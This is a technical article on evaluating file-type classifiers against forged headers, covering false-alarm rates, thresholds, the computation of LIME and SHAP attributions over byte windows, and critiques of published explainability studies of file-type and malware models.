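Catching every disguised file would hardly help in the first row, because the 9,990 false alarms would remain. Reducing false alarms matters far more, but is also harder to verify. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 undisguised files, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 0.1%.

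In the test by Karampidis and Papadourakis, the network caught 502 of the 504 forged images but also labelled 7 of the 384 genuine PDFs as images, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. At those rates, if 1 PDF in 1,000 were a disguised image, only about 5% of the network's alerts would be right. The alerts may still be useful, since the network would flag about 19,000 files in a million, and checking those with a parser is much easier than checking them all. But an alert alone would be weak evidence that a particular file is disguised, and even weaker evidence that somebody disguised it on purpose.

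The mix of files in a test can hide this. Koch and colleagues report an F1 score of 99.2% for PolyConv, their neural network for detecting polyglots, and no more than 93.3% for the existing tools they tested. But their test set had 213,109 polyglots and only 9,975 ordinary files. If they calculated F1 for polyglots over that whole set, a program that labelled every file a polyglot would score 97.7%. PolyConv clearly does better than that, so it has learned some real difference between polyglots and ordinary files. Even so, someone deciding whether to run it on a mail server, where nearly all attachments are ordinary, needs its false-alarm rate on the 9,975 ordinary files. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that staff who see too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

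### Thresholds and abstention

Users can adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms at the expense of more missed files, or the reverse. In the million-file example, suppose that a stricter threshold lowers detection from 99% to 80% and false alarms from 1% to 0.05%. The classifier then raises 800 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so about 62% of its alerts are correct, but it misses 200 disguised files instead of 10. A mail service might accept that, while an examiner looking for one crucial file might prefer the longer list of alerts from the original threshold.

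An identification tool should abstain when no file type scores above a set threshold. Nandan and colleagues made LABELER return "unknown" unless one type scored above 0.5, and it returned "unknown" for 0.8% of their test files. They used the same threshold for every type, whereas Fratantonio and colleagues set a separate one for each, which requires enough validation files of every type.

Abstention also complicates scoring, because a tool can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases. A test should therefore report the share of files the tool answered alongside its accuracy on them. Nandan and colleagues define their scores so that each "unknown" counts as a miss, which prevents a tool from improving its score by abstaining. However, this method scores a tool that abstains the same as one that reports the forged type, so tests on forged files need both figures.

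Thresholds chosen on unforged files, as Magika's were, may not work on forged ones. If a file with a forged PNG header gets a PNG score of 0.99, no reasonable threshold will reject it. The tester can include forged copies when choosing thresholds, but must make them from validation files. *CHiPS* describes the procedure needed, which is to make every such choice on the training and validation data and then use the test set once.

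### Deliberate changes

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changes designed to defeat a particular model can succeed where accidental damage does not, and that Google altered its production model in response. The accuracy measured in a forgery test therefore applies only to the alterations tested, and an opponent who can study the model may find more effective ones.

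## Computing LIME and SHAP scores for regions of bytes

LIME and SHAP estimate which bytes led to a classifier's answer for one file, whereas a forgery test measures how often false headers cause a classifier to misidentify files. Both methods replace parts of the file, run the classifier again and record how its output changes. They then give each part an attribution, a number that estimates how much it raised or lowered the output.

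Before computing LIME or SHAP scores, the analyst must choose which output to explain, which parts of the file to score, and which bytes to substitute for a part treated as absent. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution depends on assumptions like these, and that studies should report them with the scores.

### Which output to explain

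A classifier like Magika returns a score for every type, so a file's high ZIP score and its low PNG score need separate explanations. The analyst must also choose whether to explain a type's raw output or its softmax probability. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, explains the probability of one class at a time, while Sarpong and Commey define attributions for raw outputs.

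The difference between explaining a raw output and explaining a probability matters for forged headers because softmax computes each type's probability from the raw outputs of all types. In the invented two-type classifier from the previous section, the body of an archive adds 3 points to ZIP, and a PNG signature adds 5 points to PNG. The signature doesn't change ZIP's raw output, so an explanation of that output gives the signature a score of 0. But it lowers ZIP's probability from 95% to 12%, so an explanation of the probability gives it −0.83. Both scores are correct, but for a suspected disguise it is more useful to explain the probability, or the difference between the ZIP and PNG outputs, which falls from 3 to −2.

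Probabilities also compress differences near 0 and 1. Evidence that moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.90 would move one of 0.99 only to 0.999. The SHAP library's documentation therefore offers log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as an alternative unit. Percentage points are easier to explain to a court, so it may be worth reporting both.

### Which parts of the file to score

An analyst can score byte values, single positions or windows. Byte values are the natural choice for a model that reads a histogram, like St. Germain and Angichiodo's, but a score for the share of 00 bytes doesn't show where in the file those bytes are. Scores for single positions do show location, but the 2024 version of Magika reads 1,536 positions, and the number of ways to make some present and others absent has 463 digits.

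Cutting the 1,536 bytes into 64-byte windows reduces the number of features to 24, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. That is still too many to test routinely, so LIME and SHAP normally run the model on a sample of them.

The scores depend on where the windows start and end. In the ZIP archive that holds report.txt, the first 64-byte window contains the 40-byte local header and 24 bytes of compressed data, so one score covers both. The index and closing record take up the last 78 bytes, so the first 14 bytes of the index, including its signature, fall in the second-to-last window. Because 64 is a multiple of four, the windows line up with the four-byte chunks that Magika reads. With 50-byte windows, some chunks would mix original and replacement bytes.

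The analyst could instead cut the file where the local header ends and where the index begins. This gives cleaner scores, but it assumes that the file is a ZIP archive, which may be the point in dispute. Windows of equal length avoid that assumption. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a sequence and reports no known earlier systematic study of how the choice affects explanations.

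### Why byte values aren't quantities

LIME's software has a mode for tables of data, which can be applied to bytes by giving each byte position its own column. According to LIME's documentation, this mode treats every column as continuous and sorts its values into ranges, unless the user declares the column categorical. According to DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, which adapts the mode for another library, it makes altered copies by drawing new values for numerical columns from a normal distribution, and new values for categorical columns according to how often they occur in the training data.

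Ranges and normal distributions make no sense for most bytes, because bytes with close values needn't have similar meanings. A signature that requires hexadecimal 41 fails to match whether the byte is 42 or FF. In x86 machine code, 74 means "jump if equal" and 75 means "jump if not equal". A range from 4D to 7F would group the first bytes of Windows programs, ZIP archives and Linux programs together.

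The same problem arises in designing a classifier. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) presents MalConv, a neural network for detecting malware from raw bytes. Like Magika, it gives each byte value a learned vector, because using the raw numbers would imply that some values are inherently closer to each other than others are.

Some formats store quantities in bytes, such as the brightness of a pixel in a bitmap, but an analyst can only know that after identifying the format. LIME's table mode should therefore treat every column as categorical when scoring single bytes. Scoring windows avoids the question of whether byte values are quantities, because the explanation uses only whether each window is present (1) or absent (0).

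### What to put in place of an absent window

A classifier with a fixed input length needs a byte at every position, so other bytes have to replace each absent window. These replacement bytes, called the fill, determine what a score means.

| Fill | A window's score compares it with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A run of 00 bytes | Many formats contain real runs of zeros |
| Padding number, 256 | The model's own marker for "no byte here" | The model may have met it only in very short files |
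| Random bytes | Data with no structure | They resemble compressed data |
| Bytes from other files | Typical contents of the same position | The scores depend on the choice of files |

Zeros are the easiest choice, but a model may not treat them as neutral. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) compared two reference files for MalConv. The model gave a file filled with zeros a 20% chance of being malware. An empty file, which MalConv reads as a long run of the padding number 256, did not get such a score, so they used it as the reference.

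Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, found a similar problem with time series. They trained a classifier on each of 49 two-class datasets and then gave each classifier an all-zero series. In 42 cases, the classifier chose a class with a probability above 0.95. They recommend a reference for which the model gives each class a probability of about 0.5. For a model with 113 types, an analyst could look for a fill for which the model gives every type under consideration a low score.

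A window that already matches the fill always scores 0, since replacing it changes nothing. A TAR archive, for example, normally ends with at least 1,024 zero bytes. If the fill is zeros, the windows there score 0 even if the model relies on them to recognise TAR.

Random bytes may suit Magika as a fill because its training included random strings labelled UNKNOWN, but they can hide the effect of a region that already looks random. The compressed body of a ZIP archive looks almost random, so replacing it with random bytes would probably change the model's output little, and the body would get a score near 0. The same body might get a high score if the fill were zeros. An analyst who reports that "the compressed data supported the ZIP label" therefore needs to name the fill.

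Bytes from other files are more natural, but they bring in evidence for other types. If a tenth of the replacement headers come from PNG images, they raise the PNG score in a tenth of the runs. The analyst has to choose a mix of files and average the scores over many of them. Averaging the bytes themselves, as Le Nguyen and Ifrim do with time series values, wouldn't work because the average of 41 and FF is A0, which is unrelated to either.

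The fill can also either ignore the rest of the file or fit it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines an absent feature by the model's expected output given the features that are present. In holiday.png, the ZIP archive disguised as a PNG image, the index at the end makes it very likely that the file once began with 50 4B 03 04. A fill that fits would restore that signature, so the score would compare the forged header with a genuine one, whereas a fill of zeros compares it with no header. The usual software draws fill from background data without checking that it fits. Lundberg and Lee describe this as an approximation that assumes the features are independent, which parts of a structured file rarely are.

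Applying the fill to the numbers the model receives is safer than applying it to the file. Magika strips whitespace from the ends of a file, and about 1 in 43 random bytes is whitespace. Magika could therefore strip a random byte at the start, which would shift everything after it by one position.

### How LIME fits a linear model

LIME approximates the classifier near one file with a much simpler model. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a file x as the simple model g that minimises

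L(f, g, w) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier's output for the chosen type, L measures how badly g matches f near x, w sets how much each altered copy counts, and Ω penalises complexity. For a file with 24 windows, the procedure is:

1. Represent the intact file as 24 ones.
2. Choose at random how many windows to keep, then which ones, and change the rest to zeros.
3. Build the corresponding input with fill in the absent windows, run the classifier and record the ZIP probability.
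4. Give the copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the intact file and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps 5,000 times.
6. Choose up to K windows with lasso, a form of regression that reduces weak coefficients to zero.
7. Fit a linear model to those windows by minimising the sum of w(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² over all the copies z.

The fitted model is g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₂₄z₂₄, where each z is 1 or 0 and any window that step 6 rejected has a coefficient of 0. The coefficients b₁ to b₂₄ are the LIME scores. If b₁ is 0.20, the approximation predicts that restoring the first window raises the ZIP probability by 20 percentage points.

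Ribeiro and colleagues use different distance measures for text and images, and neither is an obvious choice for bytes. A simple option is to let D² be the number of absent windows. With σ² = 6, a copy with one absent window has a weight of 0.85, one with 12 absent has 0.14, and one with 23 absent has 0.02. A smaller σ makes the explanation more local, but the method does not determine which value is right.

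### How SHAP divides the score

SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the windows are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Suppose the analyst starts with nothing but fill and restores the windows one at a time, in random order, recording how much each changes the output. A window's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

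φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of windows, S is a set of windows that doesn't include window i, and v(S) is the output when only the windows in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction is the share of orderings of the M windows in which exactly the windows in S come before window i.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the intact file and the output for fill alone. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others. The first is that absent features get a score of 0. The second, consistency, is that a window's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the window contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't help with choosing the fill or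 the output.

### A disguised archive in three windows

Suppose an analyst divides holiday.png into its forged header H, its body B and its trailer T, and an invented model gives these ZIP probabilities:

| Windows present | ZIP probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| H | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 |
| T | 0.30 |
| H and B | 0.50 |
| H and T | 0.20 |
| B and T | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The windows can be restored in six orders. In the order H, B, T, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.05, 0.50 and then 0.80, so the changes are −0.05, 0.45 and 0.30.

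| Order | Change from H | Change from B | Change from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, T | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| H, T, B | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| B, H, T | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B, T, H | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| T, H, B | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| T, B, H | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average | −0.083 | 0.542 | 0.242 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.80 for the intact file and 0.10 for fill alone.

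The header's negative score means that it lowers the ZIP probability by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with the fill. It lowers the probability whatever order the regions are added in, and replacing it with the fill would raise the model's ZIP probability to 0.90. The model therefore reached the right label despite the opening bytes, mainly because of the body. In an ordinary archive, we would expect a positive score for the header, since 50 4B 03 04 is evidence for ZIP.

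A negative score is a good reason to inspect the header, but it doesn't prove that someone forged it, because accidental damage could have the same effect. The score also doesn't identify the type that the header resembles, so the analyst can repeat the calculation with the PNG probability. If the header scores well above zero for PNG and below zero for ZIP, the model has responded to it as it would to a PNG header. The analyst can then read the first 16 bytes to check whether they match one.

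Other methods give different scores from the same eight probabilities. Occlusion replaces one window at a time in the intact file and records how much the output falls. The LIME scores below use each of the eight combinations once, with D² equal to the number of absent windows and σ² = 1.

| Method | H | B | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| LIME | −0.096 | 0.563 | 0.263 | 0.730 |
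| SHAP | −0.083 | 0.542 | 0.242 | 0.700 |

All three methods rank the windows in the same order here, but only SHAP's scores add up to the 0.70 difference between the intact file and fill alone. LIME's linear model predicts 0.79 for the intact file and 0.06 for fill alone, close to the real values of 0.80 and 0.10.

### When either the header or the trailer is enough

The methods can disagree much more when two windows contain the same evidence. Suppose a model gives an ordinary archive a ZIP probability of 0.90 if the header, the trailer or both are present, and 0.10 if neither is. Replacing either alone doesn't change the probability, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. An analyst might conclude that the model doesn't use them, although replacing both would lower the probability to 0.10.

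With Shapley values, whichever window comes first in the order gets 0.80 and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.40. This is a better description of the model, but it is still incomplete, because two quite different models would produce the same values:

| | Either is enough | Each adds the same amount | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
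| Neither present | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Header or trailer alone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Both present | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion score of each | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| LIME score of each | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Erasing the header would not change the score for the model in the first column, but it would reduce the score for the model in the last column to 0.10. Occlusion scores are therefore worth reporting alongside Shapley values, especially since occlusion needs only one extra run per window.

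Real archives may contain redundant evidence, because a ZIP stores each file name twice and the max pooling in the 2024 version of Magika ignores repeats. If the model recognised archives partly by these names, replacing one copy might not change its output.

People seem to share credit in a similar way. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who earned a dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men got five, four and no questions right, so together they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this test and one other, the answers people gave most often agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. This supports SHAP as a way of presenting results, but both tests used rules simple enough for the participants to understand, so they are weak evidence about explanations of large neural networks.

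### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and WindowSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model. It fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but with different weights. A combination with s of the M windows present has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s windows from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on fill alone and on the intact file. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that software can use a large constant instead, such as a million. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights over every combination gives the exact Shapley values.

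This table compares the weights for 24 windows. The LIME column uses the earlier setting of σ² = 6, and the SHAP column sets the weight for 23 windows to 1.

| Windows present | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.000001 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP gives a copy with only one window present as much weight as a copy with only one window absent, because both clearly show the effect of a single window. Each combination in between has a tiny weight, but there are many of them. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that replacing LIME's weights with SHAP's considerably changes how much credit each feature gets for nonlinear effects.

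TreeSHAP works only on models made of decision trees, but it calculates the values exactly and quickly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives its running time as proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 100 leaves and a depth of 10, TLD² is 5 million, compared with 2²⁵⁶ combinations of the 256 byte values in a histogram. An analyst could use TreeSHAP on a decision tree like the one Karampidis and Kavallieratou tested on forged images, but not on Magika, FiFTy or MimeLens.

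TreeSHAP also requires choosing a fill. One version estimates the effect of an absent feature from how the training data passed through the trees, and another uses a separate set of background files. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions give different scores when features are correlated. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents an algorithm for both versions that can run on graphics processors.

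WindowSHAP calculates Shapley values for windows of a sequence. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues designed it for hospital records (*WindowSHAP*), and McCain (2026) later applied it to file fragments (*Explaining and Interpreting Byte-Level File Type Classification in Deep Learning Models*). The simplest version uses windows of equal length. It can also divide a window's score evenly among its positions, but the resulting byte-by-byte plot is no more detailed than the windows.

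Another version slides a window along the sequence and treats the window as one feature and everything outside it as another. Le Nguyen and Ifrim use the same arrangement in TSHAP and compute the exact Shapley value from the model's outputs for four inputs: the intact file, the file without the window, the window alone, and fill alone. In the disguised archive, this gives the header a score of ½(0.80 − 0.90 + 0.05 − 0.10), or −0.075, compared with −0.083 earlier. The header and the probabilities are the same in both calculations, but the body and trailer now count as one feature. Redrawing the windows in one part of a file can therefore change the scores in another.

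A third version, Dynamic WindowSHAP, starts with one large window and splits any window that scores above a threshold. This suits files in which a few short stretches matter. However, the published pseudocode compares the signed score with the threshold, so a forged header with a large negative score would never trigger a split. Comparing the absolute value instead would fix this.

Cancellation is harder to fix. If one half of a window raises the score by 0.30 and the other lowers it by 0.30, the window scores about 0 and the algorithm does not split it. Nayebi and colleagues count cancellation as an advantage because it removes noise between neighbouring readings. In a file, however, the two halves could be a forged signature and the genuine file name after it, which an examiner needs to separate. Starting with short windows for the first and last few hundred bytes of the file would be safer.

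### What the calculation costs

Exact Shapley values require one run of the model for every combination of windows. Sarpong and Commey call this generally infeasible above 20 features, but the limit depends on the speed of the model. At Bommarito's speeds of 1.3 milliseconds per run for Magika and 202 for MimeLens, the exact calculation with a single fill takes:

| Windows | Combinations | Magika | MimeLens |
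|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 5 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 16 | 65,536 | 85 seconds | 3.7 hours |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 6 hours | 39 days |
| 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 65 days | 27 years |

Six hours is too long for routine work but may be acceptable for one disputed file, since the result has no sampling error to dispute. The current version of Magika reads 2,048 bytes, which makes 32 windows of 64 bytes, and the computation then takes 65 days. Doubling the window length to 128 bytes reduces this to less than a minute and a half.

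Grouping bytes before calculating scores takes far less computing time than scoring each byte and adding up the scores afterwards. *ShaTS* (2025) compared the two approaches on industrial sensor data and found that the time needed for the second grew with the length of the sequence and soon exceeded the study's limit for real-time use. Nayebi and colleagues reduced processing time by 80% by merging neighbouring readings into groups of ten.

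For larger numbers of windows, KernelSHAP samples the combinations. By default, the SHAP library runs the model 2M + 2,048 times for M windows. With 24 windows, that is 2,096 runs, which take Magika about three seconds and cover roughly 1 combination in 8,000. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than averaging over random orders to reach similar accuracy.

Sampling also adds some noise to the weights. If a program draws 2,096 combinations in proportion to SHAP's weights, each combination with just one window present should come up about 12 times. By chance, one might come up 9 times and another 16, and a program that uses these counts as weights would treat the two windows unequally. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package of the same name, describes a correction that replaces the counts with weights calculated from SHAP's formula.

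Library defaults also need checking. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelSHAP function has kept only ten features by default. With 24 windows, the other 14 would get a score of exactly 0 even if the model used them, and their share of the total would be added to the scores of the ten that were kept. The R package kernelshap, by default, calculates exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling above that.

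Filling regions with bytes from other files multiplies the number of model runs, because the model has to run on every sampled combination with every background file. With 100 files, the default 2,096 combinations require 209,600 runs, which take Magika about four and a half minutes. To save time, SHAP's documentation suggests summarising the background data with k-means, a method that groups similar examples. But k-means measures similarity by treating values as quantities, so a random sample of whole files is a better choice for raw bytes.

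## What published explanations of file-type models show

An examiner who suspects a forged header needs to know whether a classifier relied on the opening bytes or on the rest of the file. An explanation can show this only if it scores positions in the file, but two published studies of file-type models score byte values instead. A 2026 thesis on file fragments scores positions, as do two 2026 theses on executable files, although the models in those two identify packers or malware families rather than file types.

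### Scores for byte values

Alam and Demir's 2024 version of *SIFT* classifies 47,482 fragments of 512 bytes, taken from seven GovDocs files for each of 20 file types. It leaves out the first 512 bytes of every file because they hold the header. Each fragment gets one weight for each of the 256 byte values. The weight is the value's share of the fragment multiplied by log(N/K), where N is the number of fragments in the dataset and K is the number that contain the value. A byte value that occurs in every fragment therefore gets a weight of 0. This formula, called TF-IDF, comes from text search, where it gives a rare word more weight than a common one such as "the".

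Alam and Demir used LIME and SHAP to choose among these features. They scored the features on 1,200 fragments, 60 of each type, and averaged the scores by type. They then dropped the features that scored below a threshold and trained a neural network with five hidden layers on the rest. The network identified the type of 82.1% of test fragments with LIME's selection and 82.0% with SHAP's.

One paper calls its features "lossless" because they include all 256 byte values, but the weights discard byte order, so no explanation of its model can attribute a prediction to a region of the fragment.

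Jinad, Islam and Shashidhar (2024), in *Interpretability and Transparency of Machine Learning in File Fragment Analysis*, explained four models that also took byte counts as input. They removed the header and footer from about 15,800 files of 14 types and counted how often each byte value occurred in the rest of each file. They call the task fragment classification, but the counts for these four models covered everything between the header and the footer.

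| Model | Accuracy | Byte values with the largest average SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40% | 00, 20 (space), 65 (the letter e) |
| Linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent | 36% | 00, 20 |
| Random forest | 51% | 00, 3C (<), 3E (>), 2F (/) |
| Neural network | 89% | 3C, 3E, 0A (line break), 00 |

Many of these results fit what we know about the formats. More commas raised the CSV score in the first three models. In the logistic regression, more zero bytes lowered the CSV score and raised the score for old Word documents, which often contain long runs of zeros. *SIFT* reports a similar pattern in its weights, where the comma has the highest average weight in CSV fragments, at 0.663, and the space has 0.939 in fragments of dBase, an old database format. But those weights describe the files before any model processes them, so they can't show what a model used.

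Lists of byte values are also easy to misread. Alam and Demir list hexadecimal 48 as the digit zero, which they say is common in EPS, a graphics format. But hexadecimal 48 is the letter H, and the digit zero is hexadecimal 30, which is 48 in decimal.

### Where LIME and SHAP agree

Jinad and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on one file that the first three models labelled as JPEG. In the LIME results across these models, they highlight the byte values 22 (the double quotation mark), 65 and 2C (the comma) as important. The comma also appears among the SHAP scores they discuss for the logistic regression. They describe 00 as the most consistently influential value under SHAP, but it isn't one of the three they highlight for LIME. They conclude that LIME reinforced SHAP's findings, but they didn't measure how far the two rankings agree.

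Jinad and colleagues also did not test their claim that the methods "effectively identify key features". A simple test would be to change the counts of the highest-scoring byte values, then those of an equal number of randomly chosen byte values, and compare how much the model's output changes. Without such a test, the evidence is that the list of high-scoring bytes looks sensible, and commas would look sensible for CSV whether or not the model used them. They do warn readers not to treat the scores as causes.

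Most of their detailed explanations are of the weaker models. They used a different file for the neural network because they had limited computing resources, so its explanation can't be compared directly with the others. They don't give the true type of the file that the first three models classified as JPEG, so readers can't tell whether the explanations describe a correct answer or a mistake. An explanation of a mistake can be useful, but readers need to know that the model was wrong.

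### Scores that don't match the model's answer

SHAP scores and the baseline add up to the model's output, so readers can quickly check a published plot by seeing whether the type with the highest output is the one the model returned. Jinad and colleagues published plots that fail this check. For the logistic regression, they report an output of 4.178 for CSV and −2.404 for JPEG, yet they say the model chose JPEG. They attribute this to "other factors", but logistic regression returns the type with the highest output, so no other factors are involved.

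The random forest's plots have a similar problem. They show outputs of about 0 for CSV and Word documents, −0.061 for GIF and −0.03 for JPEG. If these are log-odds, as the paper describes them, each of the four types has a probability of about 0.5, for a total of almost 2. They can't be probabilities, because two of them are negative.

A mix-up of files or types, or a difference in scale, could cause these contradictions. Jinad and colleagues say they normalised the counts, which should make every value 1 or less. But one of LIME's ranges for the byte 65 has a boundary at 83.79, so LIME may have received the original counts. If it did, and the models were trained on normalised counts, the explanations would describe how the models respond to inputs unlike their training data.

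In *SIFT*, the SHAP scores come from a random forest, but a neural network gives the final label. The paper names the simple model that LIME fitted, ridge regression, but not the classifier it was approximating. Alam and Demir argue that scores computed once can serve any model because LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic. But "model-agnostic" means only that both methods can run on any model, and the scores still describe the model that produced them.

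The forest recognised no JPEG fragments, while the network recognised 50% with LIME's selection and 35% with SHAP's. The forest detected 89% of gzip archives and the network 61% or 71%, depending on the selection, but the forest labelled so much other dense data as gzip that only 40% of its gzip labels were right. Models that differ this much can't be using the byte values in the same way, so the forest's scores are poor evidence about why the network labelled a particular fragment as it did.

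It is also unclear how much LIME and SHAP improved the classification. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with the forest to 83.6% with the network and the SHAP-selected features, but Alam and Demir changed both the model and the features. They don't report the network's accuracy with all the features. When they gave the SHAP-selected features to the forest, its accuracy rose only from 79.7% to 79.9%, so most of the improvement probably came from the network.

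That small rise suggests the forest didn't need the features SHAP scored lowest. But Alam and Demir didn't try dropping the same number of features at random, which might have done just as little harm. Some of their figures also conflict. A detection rate weighted by the number of fragments of each type is the same as accuracy, yet with SHAP's selection they report 82.0% for one and 83.6% for the other.

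### Seven files of each type

When fragments of the same file are in both the training and test sets, the overlap affects explanations as well as accuracy. If the model has learned to recognise that file, a faithful explanation will list features specific to the file as evidence for the format.

In *SIFT*, fragments of the same file very likely appeared in both the training and test sets. Alam and Demir trained on 37,985 fragments and tested on 9,497, which is within one fragment of an exact 80/20 split. With only 140 files, a split that kept each file whole would be unlikely to come that close. A file of average length would have had about 271 fragments in the training set and 68 in the test set. Alam and Demir also padded the last, partial fragment of each file with bytes from another fragment of the same file, so some fragments shared bytes. They chose the thresholds for LIME and SHAP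 using samples from the same dataset.

One of the 20 types is "unk", GovDocs' label for files of unknown type, and the network detected 98.2% of its fragments with LIME's selection. Since "unk" isn't a format, the network must have learned to recognize those seven particular files, unless they happened to share a format.

Some "text" labels are doubtful too. In the 2023 version of *SIFT*, the forest classified 755 of the 4,671 "text" fragments as gzip and none as "txt". Plain text doesn't resemble compressed data, so some of the seven "text" files probably weren't plain text.

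The same paper reports that the forest detected 0% of HTML fragments and 97% of JPEG fragments, but these two labels seem to have been swapped. The forest classified 563 of the 613 "HTML" fragments as gzip or PNG, a plausible error for compressed image data but not for a web page. Its few errors on "JPEG" included ten fragments classified as XML. The 2024 version's table of results by type lists 0% for JPEG.

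JPEG data is hard to identify from byte counts alone. It has a 00 after each FF, which is obvious from the order of the bytes but barely changes the counts. A 512-byte fragment has only about two FF bytes, which add about two 00 bytes to the two we would expect by chance.

Jinad and colleagues used far more files, but the number of each type was very uneven, with 88 PNG files and 3,839 HTML files. They balanced the types by adding artificial examples, made by mixing the byte counts of similar files of the same type. They don't say whether they did this before or after setting aside the test files. If they did it before, some test examples were blends of training files, which would have made it easier for the neural network to reach its 89%.

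### Scores for positions

McCain applied WindowSHAP to MoDiCo, a deep network for classifying file fragments. WindowSHAP scores windows of a fragment, so its results can show where in the fragment the evidence is. *Large-Scale File Fragment Classification via Multi-View Learning* (Hildebrand, 2026) describes MoDiCo as a work in progress that already outperforms earlier methods on several measures.

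McCain reports that MoDiCo, a large fragment classifier, relies on byte patterns that a person can interpret, and that position-based explanations made it possible to find and correct a bias in the training data. This is encouraging, but the thesis's abstract doesn't identify the patterns or the bias, or give any measure of how much the explanations helped, such as the accuracy before and after the correction.

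An explanation can also be less accurate when it is used to correct training data than when it is used in a disputed identification. Suppose that most of the PDFs in a training set came from one program, and that WindowSHAP gives high scores to the program's name. The developers can add PDFs from other programs, retrain the model and test it on new files. If accuracy improves, the correction worked, even if the explanation was only roughly right. An examiner with one disputed file has no such test. Retraining also produces a different model, so explanations of the old one no longer apply.

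A 2026 thesis from the American University of Beirut, *XAI for Detecting Packer Signatures*, goes further by testing its explanations. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short piece of code, called a stub, that unpacks the program when it runs. Attackers use packers to hide malware from scanners. The thesis's model reads raw bytes and identifies the correct packer family for 96.5% of test files. It gives a random packed program a higher score than a random unpacked one 99.4% of the time.

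The attributions refer to parts of PE, the format of Windows programs, so they can distinguish a header from a section of code. This matters because some parts are much easier to change than others. UPX, a common packer, normally names its sections UPX0 and UPX1, but anyone can rename them. A model that relied on those names would be about as easy to fool as a signature rule, while one that relied on the code of UPX's unpacking stub would be harder to fool.

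According to the thesis, the model relies on small, structurally meaningful regions, and causal tests confirmed their importance. Such tests are stronger evidence than a plausible list of byte values, but we can't tell how much stronger because the abstract doesn't report what the tests altered or how much the model's output changed.

In the last step, a generative AI model turns the evidence into a written verdict and proposes signatures for the packer. From that evidence, it named the right packer family 85.8% of the time, about 11 percentage points less often than the classifier. The selected evidence was therefore not always enough for this model to reach the classifier's answer. The thesis reports that 93.5% of the proposed signatures were grounded, presumably meaning that the evidence supports them. An examiner would have to check every signature to find the other 6.5%.

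### Blanking out sections of a program

*An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications* (De Jonge, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes its tests in much more detail. De Jonge used 10,010 disarmed malware samples and harmless programs, divided into 14 equal groups. Some were in PE format and the others in ELF, the format of Linux programs. De Jonge turned each file into a greyscale image with one pixel per byte, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to identify the file's group. The network classified 99.93% of the test files correctly.

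De Jonge explained every test file with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM requires access to a network's internals and uses gradients in the last convolutional layer to estimate which areas of an image raised the score for a class. De Jonge averaged the results over each row of the image and matched the rows to the file's named sections.

For PE files, all three methods ranked the same three sections highest: .rdata (constants such as text messages), .data (other stored values) and .eh_frame (information for handling errors). Grad-CAM and LIME ranked .text, which holds the program's code, fairly low.

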